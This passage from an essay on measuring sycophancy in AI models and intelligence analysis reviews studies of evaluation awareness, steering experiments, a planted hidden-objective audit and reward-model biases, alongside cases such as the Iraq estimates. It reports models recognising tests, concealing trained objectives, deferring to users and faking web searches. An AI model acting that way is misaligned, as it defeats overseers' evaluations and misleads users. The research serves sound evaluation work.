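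*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) similarly criticises tests that insert a belief and compare the result with an uninfluenced answer. It notes that some researchers compare models with people instead, but a model can differ from people for reasons unrelated to sycophancy.

These percentages come from advice about personal conflicts, not forecasts, so they don't carry over to intelligence questions. An examiner can still borrow the design by putting the same long history before every version of a question and changing only the user's view. If the swing then grows from 5 points to 15, the short test understated it. The examiner won't know why, though, because the history also makes the prompt look more like real use, so the model may be less likely to recognise the test.

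### How well models tell tests from real use

Joe Needham and colleagues gave models records of conversations and asked which came from tests in *Large language models often know when they are being evaluated* (2025). Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) report in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* that leading models scored well above chance.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI have since reported much higher rates in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own exchanges, each in a new conversation. In every group of standard tests, it labelled at least 98.9 percent of the exchanges as tests, compared with 5.38 percent of real conversations. Its reasoning suggested that it relied largely on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions. Many of the real conversations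 it mislabelled seemed to come from users who were informally trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

None of those groups was a sycophancy test, but many user-view tests share the exam format. Donnelly and colleagues provide some evidence that the format matters. They trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to put a section sign (§) in its answer when it recognised a test, without discussing the test in its reasoning. With no added instructions, the sign appeared in 90.8 percent of answers to MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and 7.7 percent of answers to real chat messages. It appeared in none of the answers to HarmBench, a test made up of harmful requests. Training used benchmark questions as examples of tests, so the model may partly have learned to label exam formats. Even so, an examiner who wants a realistic test should be wary of lettered options.

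These results show what a model can recognise, but not how that recognition affects its behaviour. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognising a test, saying so and acting on it. A user-view test gives a misleading score only if recognising the test changes the model's answers.

### What developers have reported

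Developers describe how they tested a new model in its system card. To measure evaluation awareness, they usually have a second model search the reasoning traces for statements such as "this looks like a test", which researchers call verbalized awareness. This search can miss a great deal, as Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 shows. Donnelly and colleagues cite the card's figures from a UK AI Security Institute comparison of the model with its predecessor.

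| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Mentioned a test without being asked | 11.0% | 2.3% |

Anyone who looked only at spontaneous mentions would have concluded that recognition was becoming rarer. Asking the model afterwards can overstate recognition, because the question may prompt a suspicion that the model didn't have while it was answering.

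Training can change the rate considerably. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports a rise from 2 to 20.6 percent between an early and a late version of one model in the same training run. In its June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that verbalized awareness was significantly higher than in earlier models and that sycophancy was markedly improved compared with Sonnet 4.6. The improvement could come from better training or from the model recognising the sycophancy test more often, and these two results alone can't show which.

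Developers also look for awareness of being tested that the model doesn't express in its text. Anthropic wrote in its card for Claude Mythos 5 that rates of awareness were significant and that the model did not always verbalize it. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of results for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model's internal activity alone indicated awareness in 6.5 percent of conversation turns, the text alone in 0.8 percent, and both in 0.3 percent. Someone who read only the text would have found about one in seven of these turns.

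Measurements of internal activity are uncertain too. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the internal activity of six open models. Given one test prompt and one real prompt, the best probe for each model ranked them correctly more than 70 percent of the time. But the probes' scores barely predicted which prompts would lead a model to mention a test. None of the several kinds of internal measurement that Donnelly and colleagues tried on their specially trained model reliably predicted when the section sign would appear. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) finds that different measures hardly correlate, and advises researchers to say which one they used.

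### Turning recognition down inside the model

A more direct approach is to weaken the model's internal signal that it is being tested and see whether its behaviour changes. For its Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic recorded the model's internal activity on pairs of prompts, one indicating a test and the other an ordinary conversation. The difference between the two recordings gives a direction associated with testing. Anthropic then pushed the model's activity away from that direction while the model answered. As a control, it did the same with directions from unrelated pairs, such as a train arriving and a train leaving.

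Suppressing one of the testing directions clearly changed the model's behaviour. The model mentioned tests less often and cooperated more with misuse and harmful instructions. Anthropic accepts that the model may therefore behave somewhat worse in real use than its tests suggest. It also offers a less worrying explanation, that reasoning about whether a request is a test may be part of how the model detects misuse, and that it would do this in real use too.

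Sycophancy did not increase. Scores stayed near zero in every condition and did not differ meaningfully between the testing directions and the random controls. This is encouraging, because if recognising the test had been holding sycophancy down, suppressing that recognition should have raised the scores.

This experiment is limited evidence. When Anthropic checked how well the suppression worked in a separate blackmail scenario, signs of unspoken awareness of being tested fell but remained fairly common. The sycophancy test may also have been too easy. According to the card, such tests often check whether the model agrees with unsupported claims, and internal signals of scepticism about the supernatural grew stronger on these tests during training. A model can refuse to endorse a ghost story and still raise a forecast by 10 points for a hopeful commander. Repeating the experiment with a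 user-view test on open forecasts would be far more informative.

Few other experiments test sycophancy directly, and those on other behaviour have had mixed results. Donnelly and colleagues cite one in which changing models' awareness of being tested shifted their safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction of the shift varied by model. They cite another in which adding or removing statements about a test had little or no effect on open models' answers.

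Recognising the test might even increase a model's measured deference. Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* that models may behave badly in some tests because researchers seem to expect it. Training models to be more sycophantic made them more sensitive to signs of a test. If that holds more widely, recognition may distort deference scores most for the most deferential models, and an examiner couldn't assume that it always lowers them.

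### Prompts taken from real use

Telling the model that it is talking to a real user is the simplest remedy, but it doesn't work well. When Baek and colleagues told models that they were in deployment, the models still classified between 15 and 55 percent of the exchanges as tests. Passages written in the style of AI researchers, with technical terms and citations, raised the rate by 13 to 27 percentage points. An examiner who writes all the prompts herself may therefore give the test away by her style.

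She can take prompts from real conversations instead. Williams and colleagues removed identifying details from ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user message, and had a newer model write the next reply. When GPT-5.2 wrote the replies, a separate copy of it classified 5.12 percent of the resulting conversations as tests, compared with 5.38 percent of conversations from real use.

The replays also predicted real behaviour fairly well. Across several releases, OpenAI had results from both replays and deliberately difficult prompts for 13 cases in which the rate of a type of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replays predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, and the difficult prompts in seven. But some forecasts were far off. GPT-5.4 pretended to search the web while using its browser as a calculator about 21 times as often as the replays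 had predicted. Sycophancy was not among the 20 types of behaviour the researchers tracked for that model, so the method's accuracy on it is unknown.

Replaying a user's message shows only how the model answers that user. To measure a bend, the examiner also needs the answer that a user with another view would have received. She could find conversations in which people stated an opinion, delete the opinion, and run both versions many times. Comparing the answers measures the shift from a neutral baseline without inventing a user. Deleting a sentence is less likely to make the prompt artificial than inserting one, although later sentences may refer to the deleted one. To measure the difference between the answers optimists and pessimists receive, she would still have to write the opposite opinion, preferably in the user's own style.

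Users' views also vary naturally in records of past use. If fifty officers ask about the same field report, some will be hopeful and some doubtful, and the examiner can compare the answers they received. The model had no test to recognise in these conversations because they were ordinary use. But hopeful officers may also have attached better news or asked a narrower question, so the evidence, E, may differ along with the preference, P. Matching the conversations by report and question helps, but it can leave very few to compare. The examiner could also delete the opinions and replay the same conversations to see how much of the difference remains.

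Outside examiners rarely have access to such records, so Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Estimates of how often problems occurred were off by an average factor of 2.44 when based on WildChat, compared with 1.75 when based on recent private data. OpenAI notes on its alignment blog that people who volunteered to share their conversations may not represent more sensitive uses. Intelligence work is among the most sensitive uses, so an agency would do better to replay its own records, if its privacy and classification rules allow that.

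### Checking the test for realism

Before running a test, the examiner can mix her prompts with real ones and ask a model to pick out the tests. The model will mistake some real prompts for tests too, so she should compare the rates at which it flags each kind. If it flags 6 percent of her prompts and 5 percent of the real ones, hers look reasonably natural. If it flags 60 percent of hers, she should rewrite them and try again.

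Williams and colleagues used a stricter check for coding sessions, in which a model's work depends on files and other software. They showed a judge based on GPT-5.4 a real continuation and a simulated one, and asked which was real. The judge picked the basic simulation only 11.6 percent of the time. They then gave the simulator the original session, the code as it stood at the time, records of earlier software responses and read-only access to online services. With these, the judge picked the simulation 49.5 percent of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. An agency could use the same check if its assistant searches databases before it answers.

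A passed check shows only that one judge, asked in one way, couldn't tell the difference. Another model, or the same model after an update, might be able to, so the examiner should repeat the check whenever she repeats the test.

She can also compare runs whose reasoning traces mention a test with runs whose traces don't. *Propensity Inference (2026)* could analyse such mentions only in models whose reasoning was consistently available. Both groups should contain the same questions, because the most artificial prompts may produce more mentions and different swings.

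Discarding the runs in which the model mentions a test isn't enough, because the model can recognise a test without mentioning it. In the earlier example, the model recognised the test in half the runs, which reduced the measured swing from its true value of 14 points to 8. If it recognised the test in 2,000 of 4,000 runs but mentioned it in only 160, discarding those 160 would leave the other 1,840 in the sample and raise the measured swing only to 8.25 points.

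### Records that predate the inquiry

Analysts recognise tests too. Central Command's witnesses knew they were speaking under oath to investigators, and the forensic experts in Murrie and colleagues' experiment might have scored the files differently if they had known its purpose. An analyst can choose her words in an interview, but she can't adapt a draft she wrote before anyone complained. Older drafts and emails are therefore especially valuable, provided that the examiner can establish their dates and that nobody has selectively deleted them.

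People sometimes write with a future reader in mind. Joe Kent's remark that some might view his request as political suggests that he had thought about how it would look. An email written after a complaint becomes known deserves more caution than an earlier one, and a sudden change in editing at that point may be informative.

An AI model's saved answers to real users are the closest equivalent to those older drafts, since nobody wrote the questions as a test. The model may still have mistaken some of the questions for tests, as GPT-5.2 did when it classified real conversations.

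## Biases shared by all users and raters

A user-view test will miss any bias that affects every user alike, even if the model can't tell the test from real use. Such a bias cancels out when the examiner subtracts one answer from another, just as the unknown correct answer does.

Suppose the field reports justify a 40 percent chance that the partner army is improving. The raters whose scores were used to train the model liked good news, so it learned to add 15 points to forecasts of this kind. It also shifts its forecast 5 points toward any view the user states. These figures are invented.

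| What the user says | Evidence justifies | Raters' taste adds | User's view adds | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects improvement | 0.40 | +0.15 | +0.05 | 0.60 |
| States no view | 0.40 | +0.15 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Expects no improvement | 0.40 | +0.15 | −0.05 | 0.50 |

The examiner sees only the last column. She subtracts 0.50 from 0.60, gets a swing of 0.10, and correctly concludes that each user moved the forecast by 5 points. She learns nothing about the other 15 points, even though the pessimist's forecast is still 10 points higher than the reports justify. Running the test on more questions would only give her a more precise estimate of the swing.

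The neutral baseline doesn't reveal this bias, because the same model answers the neutral user and adds the same 15 points. If the developer removed all deference to the user's stated view, the model would output 0.55 for every user and pass the test perfectly.

The judgment is J(E, P, R), where R stands for the preferences of the rater population. A user-view test changes P and keeps E and R fixed. The 15 points aren't a bend toward this particular customer under the definition used so far. But they mislead a commander who hopes for progress just as badly as such a bend would, and an examiner has to vary R to find the cause.

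### How raters' tastes become a model's habits

Raters can pass on their preferences without intending to. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests that egocentric bias may lead raters to endorse answers that match their own beliefs and worldview. If most raters believe that training missions usually work, they may favour answers that reflect this belief, even when the user doubts it.

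Raters may also reward a pleasant manner. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 200 people discuss contested policies with one of four versions of the same model, and had another 198 use them for feedback on emails. Participants rated the version told to put accuracy before agreement as less respectful and less satisfying than the others. Yet when a user insisted on a wrong answer, that version was right 81.9 percent of the time, compared with 59.6 percent for the model without special instructions. Training on such ratings would probably move the model away from the more accurate version. However, participants rated whole conversations, and raters who compare two answers side by side might judge differently.

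A bias toward confident wording can affect answers even when the user expresses no opinion. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, which stand in for raters during training. It compared two versions of the same answer, one direct and one beginning "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". When the answer was wrong, all five reward models tended to score the direct version higher, although the hedged one was less misleading. Hedging the correct answer reduced the reward models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one by an average of 22.6 percent. A model trained on these scores might present unclear evidence as clear to optimistic and pessimistic users alike.

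Fein and colleagues' method is useful to anyone with access to a reward model, because it changes the answer and keeps the user the same. An examiner could write a hopeful and a gloomy assessment of the same mixed reports and compare the scores the model gives them. She would first have to decide, again without an answer key, that the reports support both equally well. Developers can also overcorrect for a bias. An older reward model in the study scored long answers higher, while several newer ones penalised length so much that they sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

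*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* explains mathematically how training strengthens a lean in the reward. In an idealised version of preference training, the developer multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Here r is the answer's reward and β is how strongly training pursues reward. For any property that an answer either has or lacks, the share of answers with that property changes by

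p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the share before training, m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(βr) among answers with and without the property, and Z is the average among all answers. The paper applies this to agreement with a user's false belief, but the proof covers any such property, including optimism, and works even if the user has said nothing.

Suppose a model can write only "improving" or "not improving", and before training it writes "improving" 40 percent of the time. Raters who compare the two answers choose "improving" 65 percent of the time, which is odds of 1.86. If the reward model reproduces those choices and β is 1, training multiplies the model's odds by the same number:

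0.67 × 1.86 ≈ 1.24, a probability of 55 percent

If β is 2, training multiplies the odds by 1.86 twice. The model then writes "improving" 70 percent of the time, which makes it more one-sided than the raters were.

Because of the factor p(1 − p), the same taste among raters has the most effect where the model was undecided, which makes it especially relevant to questions without known answers. If the first calculation had started with a model that wrote "improving" only 2 percent of the time, training would have brought that to less than 4 percent, a rise of under 2 points instead of 15.

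The paper also tested real reward models on questions where a user states a false belief. For each prompt, it compared the scores of 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the belief. Agreement earned the higher average reward on 30 to 40 percent of prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers increased agreement on those prompts and reduced it on the others. Optimising for reward can therefore reduce agreement as well as increase it, and nobody can tell which it will do on a new subject without measuring the reward.

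Some developers replace human raters with AI judges, which can have biases of their own. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model to write grading rules for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The rules for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each of 20 values, the researchers trained a small model under rules that emphasised the value, and again under rules that favoured its opposite. Inappropriate agreement was 0.34 percentage points higher under the rules that emphasised the values after 10 training steps, and 2.95 points higher after 1,000. The researchers had picked values likely to produce this effect, and 20 values chosen at random gave results in both directions, so the experiment shows how the problem can arise but not how common it is.

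### Comparing a model with its earlier self

The most direct way to vary R is to remove it. An examiner can put the same neutral question to the finished model and to a checkpoint (a copy saved during training) from before preference training. If the average forecast rises from 0.42 to 0.55, the later training added 13 percentage points. Because the question is neutral, the rise is not a response to a user's view.

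This comparison assumes that the earlier checkpoint is free of the raters' taste. It also assumes that preference training didn't make the model better at reading evidence, because a better reading of the field reports could also raise a forecast. The checkpoint also has to be able to answer the question. A model that has only learned to predict text often rambles, and Yang and colleagues had to discard such models' incoherent answers before scoring the rest.

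Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, made an early comparison of this kind. They gave nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 multiple-choice questions from American opinion polls and compared the answers with those of 60 demographic groups. In the main test, the prompt contained no information about the user. The table shows some results for two OpenAI models, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

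| Group | davinci (no preference training) | text-davinci-003 (trained on human feedback) |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The older model matched liberals and very conservative people about equally well. The newer one matched every group less well, but the drop was smaller for liberals and the wealthy. It also tended to put nearly all its probability on one option, such as approval of President Biden, on questions that divided real groups.

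OpenAI had already acknowledged the raters' influence in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which described its method as "aligning to demonstrations and preferences provided by our training labelers". Santurkar and colleagues found that the groups OpenAI's later models matched best resembled those labelers, many of whom were young and had degrees. They warned that this didn't prove the labelers had caused the shift, because OpenAI hadn't disclosed who rated its commercial models. They also compared products rather than checkpoints from one training run, so other changes may have contributed. The models are long obsolete, so the result is more useful as a demonstration of the researchers' method than as a description of current systems.

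Santurkar and colleagues also told the models to answer as a member of a particular group would. Most models' answers moved somewhat closer to that group's, but by roughly the same proportion for every group. Changing the group in the prompt therefore did not remove the shared bias, and a model that had matched liberals best usually still did.

Yang and colleagues found that small open models were already sycophantic before preference training, which might seem to suggest that raters weren't the cause. They also measured how strongly the training data activated a pattern of internal activity that they had linked to sycophancy. Fine-tuning examples activated it about as strongly as the preference data did. Fine-tuning used between 7 and 43 times as many examples, and the four datasets that scored highest on this measure in each model family were all fine-tuning datasets.

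This is a good reason not to blame preference training alone, but human preferences may still be a cause. Yang and colleagues note that more advanced models wrote much of the fine-tuning data, and those models had already been through preference training. An older group of raters could have shaped the "before" checkpoint through that data. In the example, if 10 of the 15 points came from that data, the checkpoint would answer 0.50 and the finished model 0.55, so the examiner would find only 5 of the 15. Yang and colleagues' percentages also measure deference to users, so they don't show where a bias common to all users begins.

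### Changing the raters

A developer can also train two copies of the same model on ratings from different people. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to questions about gender. All participants rated items from the same set of 1,761 prompts and answers. The researchers trained separate models on ratings from liberals and conservatives, from women and men, and from White and Black participants, using an equal number of ratings from each group in a pair. They did this with seven starting models.

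Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 5.0 percentage points better on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings. The difference between models trained on White and Black raters' ratings was 4.7 points on the same measure, and the difference between those trained on women's and men's ratings was 3.4 points on toxicity. These modest effects are unsurprising given how much members of the same group disagreed. Their agreement on toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

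The design provides good evidence that raters' preferences affect the finished model, because it keeps the starting model and the number of ratings the same. In the partner army example, a developer could recruit one pool of raters who support the training mission and another who oppose it. If the resulting models answer the same neutral question with 0.60 and 0.45, the difference probably comes from the raters.

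Two equal forecasts would be much harder to interpret, because the comparison reveals only preferences that the pools of raters don't share. If supporters and opponents of the mission all prefer a confident answer, both models will be overconfident and their forecasts will not differ. An examiner therefore has to guess which characteristic of the raters matters before she recruits them. If she divides them by politics, she might miss an assumption they share because of their profession or nationality.

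Raters' judgments depend on their instructions as well as on who they are. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared how often people preferred the more agreeable of two answers when a user had made an invalid moral claim. Among users voting on a public website, the more agreeable answer won more often than it lost, by 23.4 percentage points. Among annotators from five countries in a project designed to study diverse values, it lost more often than it won, by 2.3 points. The two groups saw different answers and had different tasks, so the gap isn't due only to who they were.

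Outsiders who can't train a model can compare finished models from companies that use different raters. Santurkar and colleagues found that the opinions of AI21's feedback-trained model stayed close to those of models without feedback training, while OpenAI's moved away, so training on feedback doesn't always produce the same opinions. But the companies also used different text, models and methods, and Ali and colleagues found that such choices can matter more than who the raters are. In their study, keeping every rater's score reduced toxicity about 53 percent more than taking a majority vote. A difference between two companies' models therefore justifies further investigation but doesn't measure their raters' tastes.

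Agreement between different companies' assistants is even weaker evidence. Ali and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison in which 21 leading models varied much less in their preferences than 15,000 people in five countries did. The companies train their models on much of the same internet text, and some also use answers written by one another's models. If an agency gets 0.55 from five assistants, the agreement may come from a shared bias.

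### Finding an objective that someone planted

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025), a paper from Anthropic, tested whether auditors could find a bias toward the reward model itself. The researchers made up 52 quirks of reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores if they include chocolate. They trained a model on invented documents describing these quirks, then trained it to exploit some of them and not to reveal that it was doing so. The model also began to exploit quirks that appeared only in the documents.

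A user-view test would be a poor way to find this behaviour. The model added chocolate because a reward model would supposedly score it highly, so a user who loves chocolate and a user with no opinion about it could both get the same odd recipe.

Four teams had three days to find and explain worrying behaviour in a model, without knowing what the researchers had planted in it. Three teams could inspect the model's internal workings and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. They searched the data, probed the model's behaviour, and used a tool that separates its internal activity into recognisable concepts. The fourth team, which could only send prompts and read the replies, did not find the objective.

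Only one team had restricted access, so differences in skill could explain some of this result. The successful teams also had an advantage that ordinary auditors lack, because the training data contained documents that described the bias outright. When a real rater prefers good news, the only evidence in the data is a long list of choices between answers. Still, the result should concern an intelligence agency that buys access to a model through a supplier's interface. If the supplier won't share checkpoints or preference data, the agency should at least ask it to run the comparisons and report the results.

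### A whole service with one assumption

An intelligence service can have a shared bias too. If every analyst and reviewer assumes that an army with new equipment must be getting better, reviewers find no judgments to soften, no office raises an objection, and analysts can truthfully say that nobody pressured them. Drafts, emails and interviews would not reveal the bias.

The October 2002 American estimate of Iraq's weapons may be an example. The intelligence scholar James Wirtz told Defense Media Network that he and others had looked for politicization in it and "really found no evidence". He said the agencies and the Bush administration already shared the basic view that Saddam Hussein wanted such weapons and would get them sooner or later. An official who hears what he already believes has little reason to press for changes, so the analysts could be truthful in denying pressure even though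 their estimate was seriously wrong.

An intelligence service can do the equivalent of changing the raters by consulting analysts who work for someone else. In *Reports, politics, and intelligence failures* (2006), a review of the official inquiries, the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that political pressure was not the main cause of the American failure, because the services of Russia, France, Germany and Canada had come to similar conclusions although their governments opposed the war. If analysts made the same mistake for customers who wanted the opposite answer, the American customer's wishes can't be the whole explanation.

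Thomas Powers, who writes about intelligence, denied in The New York Review of Books that these countries shared the American view. He pointed out that Germany had warned the CIA not to trust old reports from "Curveball", a source on Iraqi biological weapons. That warning is good evidence that German officials doubted an important source, but it doesn't show what they concluded about Iraq's chemical or nuclear programmes. To settle the dispute, someone would have to compare the services' estimates for each type of weapon, including how confident each service was.

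Canada is the clearest exception to Jervis's claim. According to paNOW, a later paper based on Canadian assessments from 2002 and 2003 found that the country's analysts had judged Iraq to have no active programme for weapons of mass destruction. The paper calls the absence of significant pressure on them the "most notable difference" from other countries. Canada belongs to the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing alliance with the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand. Analysts across the alliance largely worked from the same information, according to *History of military intelligence* (2020), a blog post about a Canadian news report on the research.

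If so, Canada comes close to a comparison that an intelligence agency can't run on itself, in which the customer changes while E stays nearly fixed. It isn't a controlled experiment, because Canadian analysts may also have had better methods or more experience of the region. A government reluctant to go to war might also have welcomed a sceptical assessment. The analysts' judgment could have bent toward that preference and still been right, though the paper's finding of little outside pressure makes such a bend less likely.

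Two Australian intelligence agencies differed in their judgments on Iraq before the war. The Strategist's *Iraq lessons learned* recounts a parliamentary committee's finding that the Defence Intelligence Organisation was sceptical throughout. The Office of National Assessments, which served the prime minister, hardened its view as he moved toward war, with a sudden change in September 2002. The prime minister was close to only the second agency, so he could have influenced its judgment. An examiner would need to check whether new reports arrived that month and whether both agencies received them.

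Another reply to Jervis is that the foreign services weren't independent, because they shared sources and assumptions. An official review published by the CIA found that American analysis relied heavily on information acquired before late 1998. Services that depended on the same old reports and assumed that Saddam would have kept his weapons could all have made the same mistake. In that case, their agreement was very weak evidence that the weapons existed.

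Jervis could still be right about pressure, since a common source is another explanation for the error and supports his view that analysts could have made it without being pushed. The objection becomes serious if the foreign services also relied on American conclusions. Suppose American analysts raised an estimate from 50 to 80 percent to please the White House, and an ally with no information of its own adopted the 80. The two services would agree, but the ally's estimate would have the same bias. Comparing services is fairer when they have seen the same raw reports, but the comparison can become useless if one has also seen the other's judgments.

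Comparing one intelligence service's assessments over time avoids some of these problems, as comparing checkpoints does for a model. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) found that the shift from earlier American assessments to the October 2002 estimate "suggests, but does not prove" that policymakers' views had begun to influence analysts that year. This comparison can show a change in 2002, but it would miss an assumption that analysts had held since 1998, because that assumption would appear in both sets of estimates.

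The evidence supports a mixed explanation. An old assumption can explain the widespread belief that Iraq still had some weapons, and pressure is a plausible reason why some assessments became firmer in 2002. The judgments of Canada's analysts and Australia's defence analysts count against the view that the available information made the error unavoidable.

Unlike the American agencies, the UN weapons inspectors reported to the Security Council, and they were visiting sites in Iraq by December 2002, according to SIPRI's *Twenty years ago in Iraq, ignoring the expert weapons inspectors*. Because they had seen evidence that Washington's analysts had not, a disagreement between the two groups couldn't isolate the White House's influence on the analysts. But this evidence also put the inspectors in a better position to expose an assumption that all the analysts shared.

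An agency assessing the partner army could use both kinds of comparison. It could give the raw field reports, without its own conclusion, to an ally that has no part in the training mission. If the ally puts the chance of improvement at 40 percent and the agency says 55, the mission may be influencing the agency's judgment. If both say 55, they may still share the belief that new equipment makes an army better. Sending a team to visit the checkpoints and count the ammunition would be a better test of that belief.

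## When the reviewer serves the same customer

All the methods so far depend on someone deciding what counts as a bend. At Central Command, an investigator had to decide whether "deliberate progress" sounded better than "slow progress". In a user-view test, a person or an AI model may have to decide which of two answers is more optimistic. Nobody can check these decisions against the right answer, and whoever makes them may have a customer of their own.

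Suppose a new intelligence director has publicly accused his predecessors of slanting an assessment and asks his staff to review it. If the assessment was slanted, they will report a slant 90 percent of the time. If it wasn't, they will still report one 60 percent of the time, because they know what he expects. An outsider who thought a slant 50 percent likely should raise that to 60 percent if the staff report one, but lower it to 20 percent if they clear the assessment. These figures are invented, but they show why a finding that disappoints the reviewer's customer deserves more weight than one that pleases him.

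### Three reviews of one assessment

In December 2016 President Obama told James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, to gather what the agencies knew about Russian interference in that year's election. The CIA, FBI and National Security Agency (NSA) wrote an assessment in a few weeks. Its most disputed judgment was that Vladimir Putin had "aspired" to help Donald Trump win. The CIA and FBI expressed high confidence in this judgment, while the NSA expressed moderate confidence.

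Critics suspect that the assessment bent toward Obama, who had ordered it. Three official reviews have examined it. The first two are the fourth volume of the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election* (April 2020) and the CIA's *Tradecraft Review of the 2016 Intelligence Community Assessment on Russian Election Interference* (2025). Republican staff began the third, the House Intelligence Committee's *Majority Staff Report on the Intelligence Community Assessment (ICA)* (2025), in 2017, but it stayed classified until Tulsi Gabbard released it at Trump's direction in July 2025. ODNI's *New Evidence Uncovers Obama-Directed Creation of False Intelligence Report* (2025), released with it, summarizes the report. The House Intelligence Committee's *Background on Development of the 2017 HPSCI Majority Staff Report* (2025) describes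 how the staff worked.

| | Senate committee | CIA | House majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who commissioned it | The whole committee, unanimously | John Ratcliffe, Trump's CIA director | Devin Nunes, the Republican chairman |
| Evidence | Source documents, and 25 interviews and hearings with over 40 officers, always with both parties represented | CIA material already given to congressional investigations | 20 interviews and over 1,000 documents |
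| Pressure on analysts | Drafters reported none | Drafters reported none, but agency heads were too involved | The CIA director overruled senior officers |
| The "aspired" judgment | Both confidence levels were justified | It merited only moderate confidence | The authors ignored intelligence that contradicted it |

The drafters told the Senate committee and the CIA's reviewers much the same thing about pressure, but the two groups weighed it differently. The Senate committee reported that no witness had seen any attempt to politicize the findings. The CIA's reviewers also considered the conditions under which the draft was written and reviewed. The main authors had less than a week to write it and less than two days to coordinate it with other agencies. John Brennan, then the CIA director, told his staff one business day before the only coordination meeting that the agency heads already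 had a "strong consensus" on Russia's intent. One manager said that other managers who would normally have reviewed the draft opted out, partly because of the political atmosphere. Asking the drafters whether they felt pressured could not reveal why those managers opted out.

The reviews also conflict over the Steele dossier, a collection of unverified reports about Trump and Russia by a former British intelligence officer. The Senate committee found that the authors had not used it in the body of the assessment or to support any judgment. The CIA found a reference to it in the main text, as the fourth supporting point under the "aspired" judgment, and the House report, as quoted by ODNI, makes a similar finding. The CIA and House reviewers may have had reasons to look for such a flaw, but anyone with the right clearance can check the document. The Senate committee may have meant that the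 authors did not rely on the dossier, which fits the testimony that CIA analysts had fought to keep it out.

The CIA's review partly supports each side on the underlying intelligence. It confirms that the authors cited one report but left out a passage suggesting that Putin was more ambivalent about who won. The "aspired" judgment also depended heavily on a single secret report, and one senior officer said "five people read it five ways" about a key clause in that report. However, the reviewers checked the raw intelligence and found the authors' reading the most consistent with it. That counts against the House majority's charge that the authors mischaracterized intelligence, at least for the most important report.

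The official descriptions differ more than the findings do. In ODNI's press release, Gabbard described a "treasonous conspiracy" to manufacture the assessment. The CIA's reviewers called the assessment as a whole "defensible" and most of its tradecraft robust. The Washington Times (2018) reported that the House committee itself had found most of the analysis sound but had faulted the judgments on Putin's strategic intentions.

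A rushed process and an overconfident judgment don't show that Putin was neutral. DiResta (2025), in *Retconning ‘Russiagate’*, points out that the CIA review criticised the process without disputing that Russia favoured Trump. She led one of the research teams that later studied Russian social media accounts for the Senate committee and found that they had strongly promoted him. That is good evidence that the judgment was right, but the analysts could still have reached it for the wrong reasons.

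The Senate committee's verdict is more credible because its Republican chairman, Richard Burr, endorsed a conclusion that a president of his own party rejected. But the committee had to trust the agencies to report the most sensitive material accurately. The CIA analysts who called the assessment "defensible" likewise disappointed a director who had publicly criticized it, although they had an interest in protecting their agency's reputation. The House staff complained that they saw only the raw reports that the Director of National Intelligence identified as sources, and that the FBI refused them access to its working-level analysts. These limits could have hidden evidence for or against their case.

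Any new inquiry will have to allow for what its witnesses could lose. According to WLRN's *Ex-CIA chief issued subpoena in Trump 'grand conspiracy' investigation, lawyer says* (2026), Brennan is the target of a criminal investigation into whether he lied to Congress about how the assessment was made. His lawyers call the allegation false. A former colleague interviewed today might fear that candid answers would help prosecutors, or that defending Brennan would anger the administration.

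### Nineteen reports withdrawn

In February 2026 Ratcliffe ordered the retraction or substantial revision of 19 CIA reports from the previous decade. The agency said they fell short of analytic standards and "failed to be independent of political consideration" (CIA, 2026). The President's Intelligence Advisory Board had selected them from hundreds of reports, and an internal review led by Ratcliffe's deputy, Michael Ellis, agreed. The new members Trump had named to the board a year earlier included Devin Nunes (The Signal, *CIA retracts intelligence reports, citing political bias*, 2026), who had commissioned the House report and now helped advise on which other reports were biased.

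The CIA published redacted versions of three. One, from 2015, described pressure on LGBT activists in the Middle East and North Africa. Another, from July 2020, in Trump's first term, warned that contraceptive shortages during the pandemic threatened economic development. The third, from 2021, examined women's role in radicalizing and recruiting white violent extremists.

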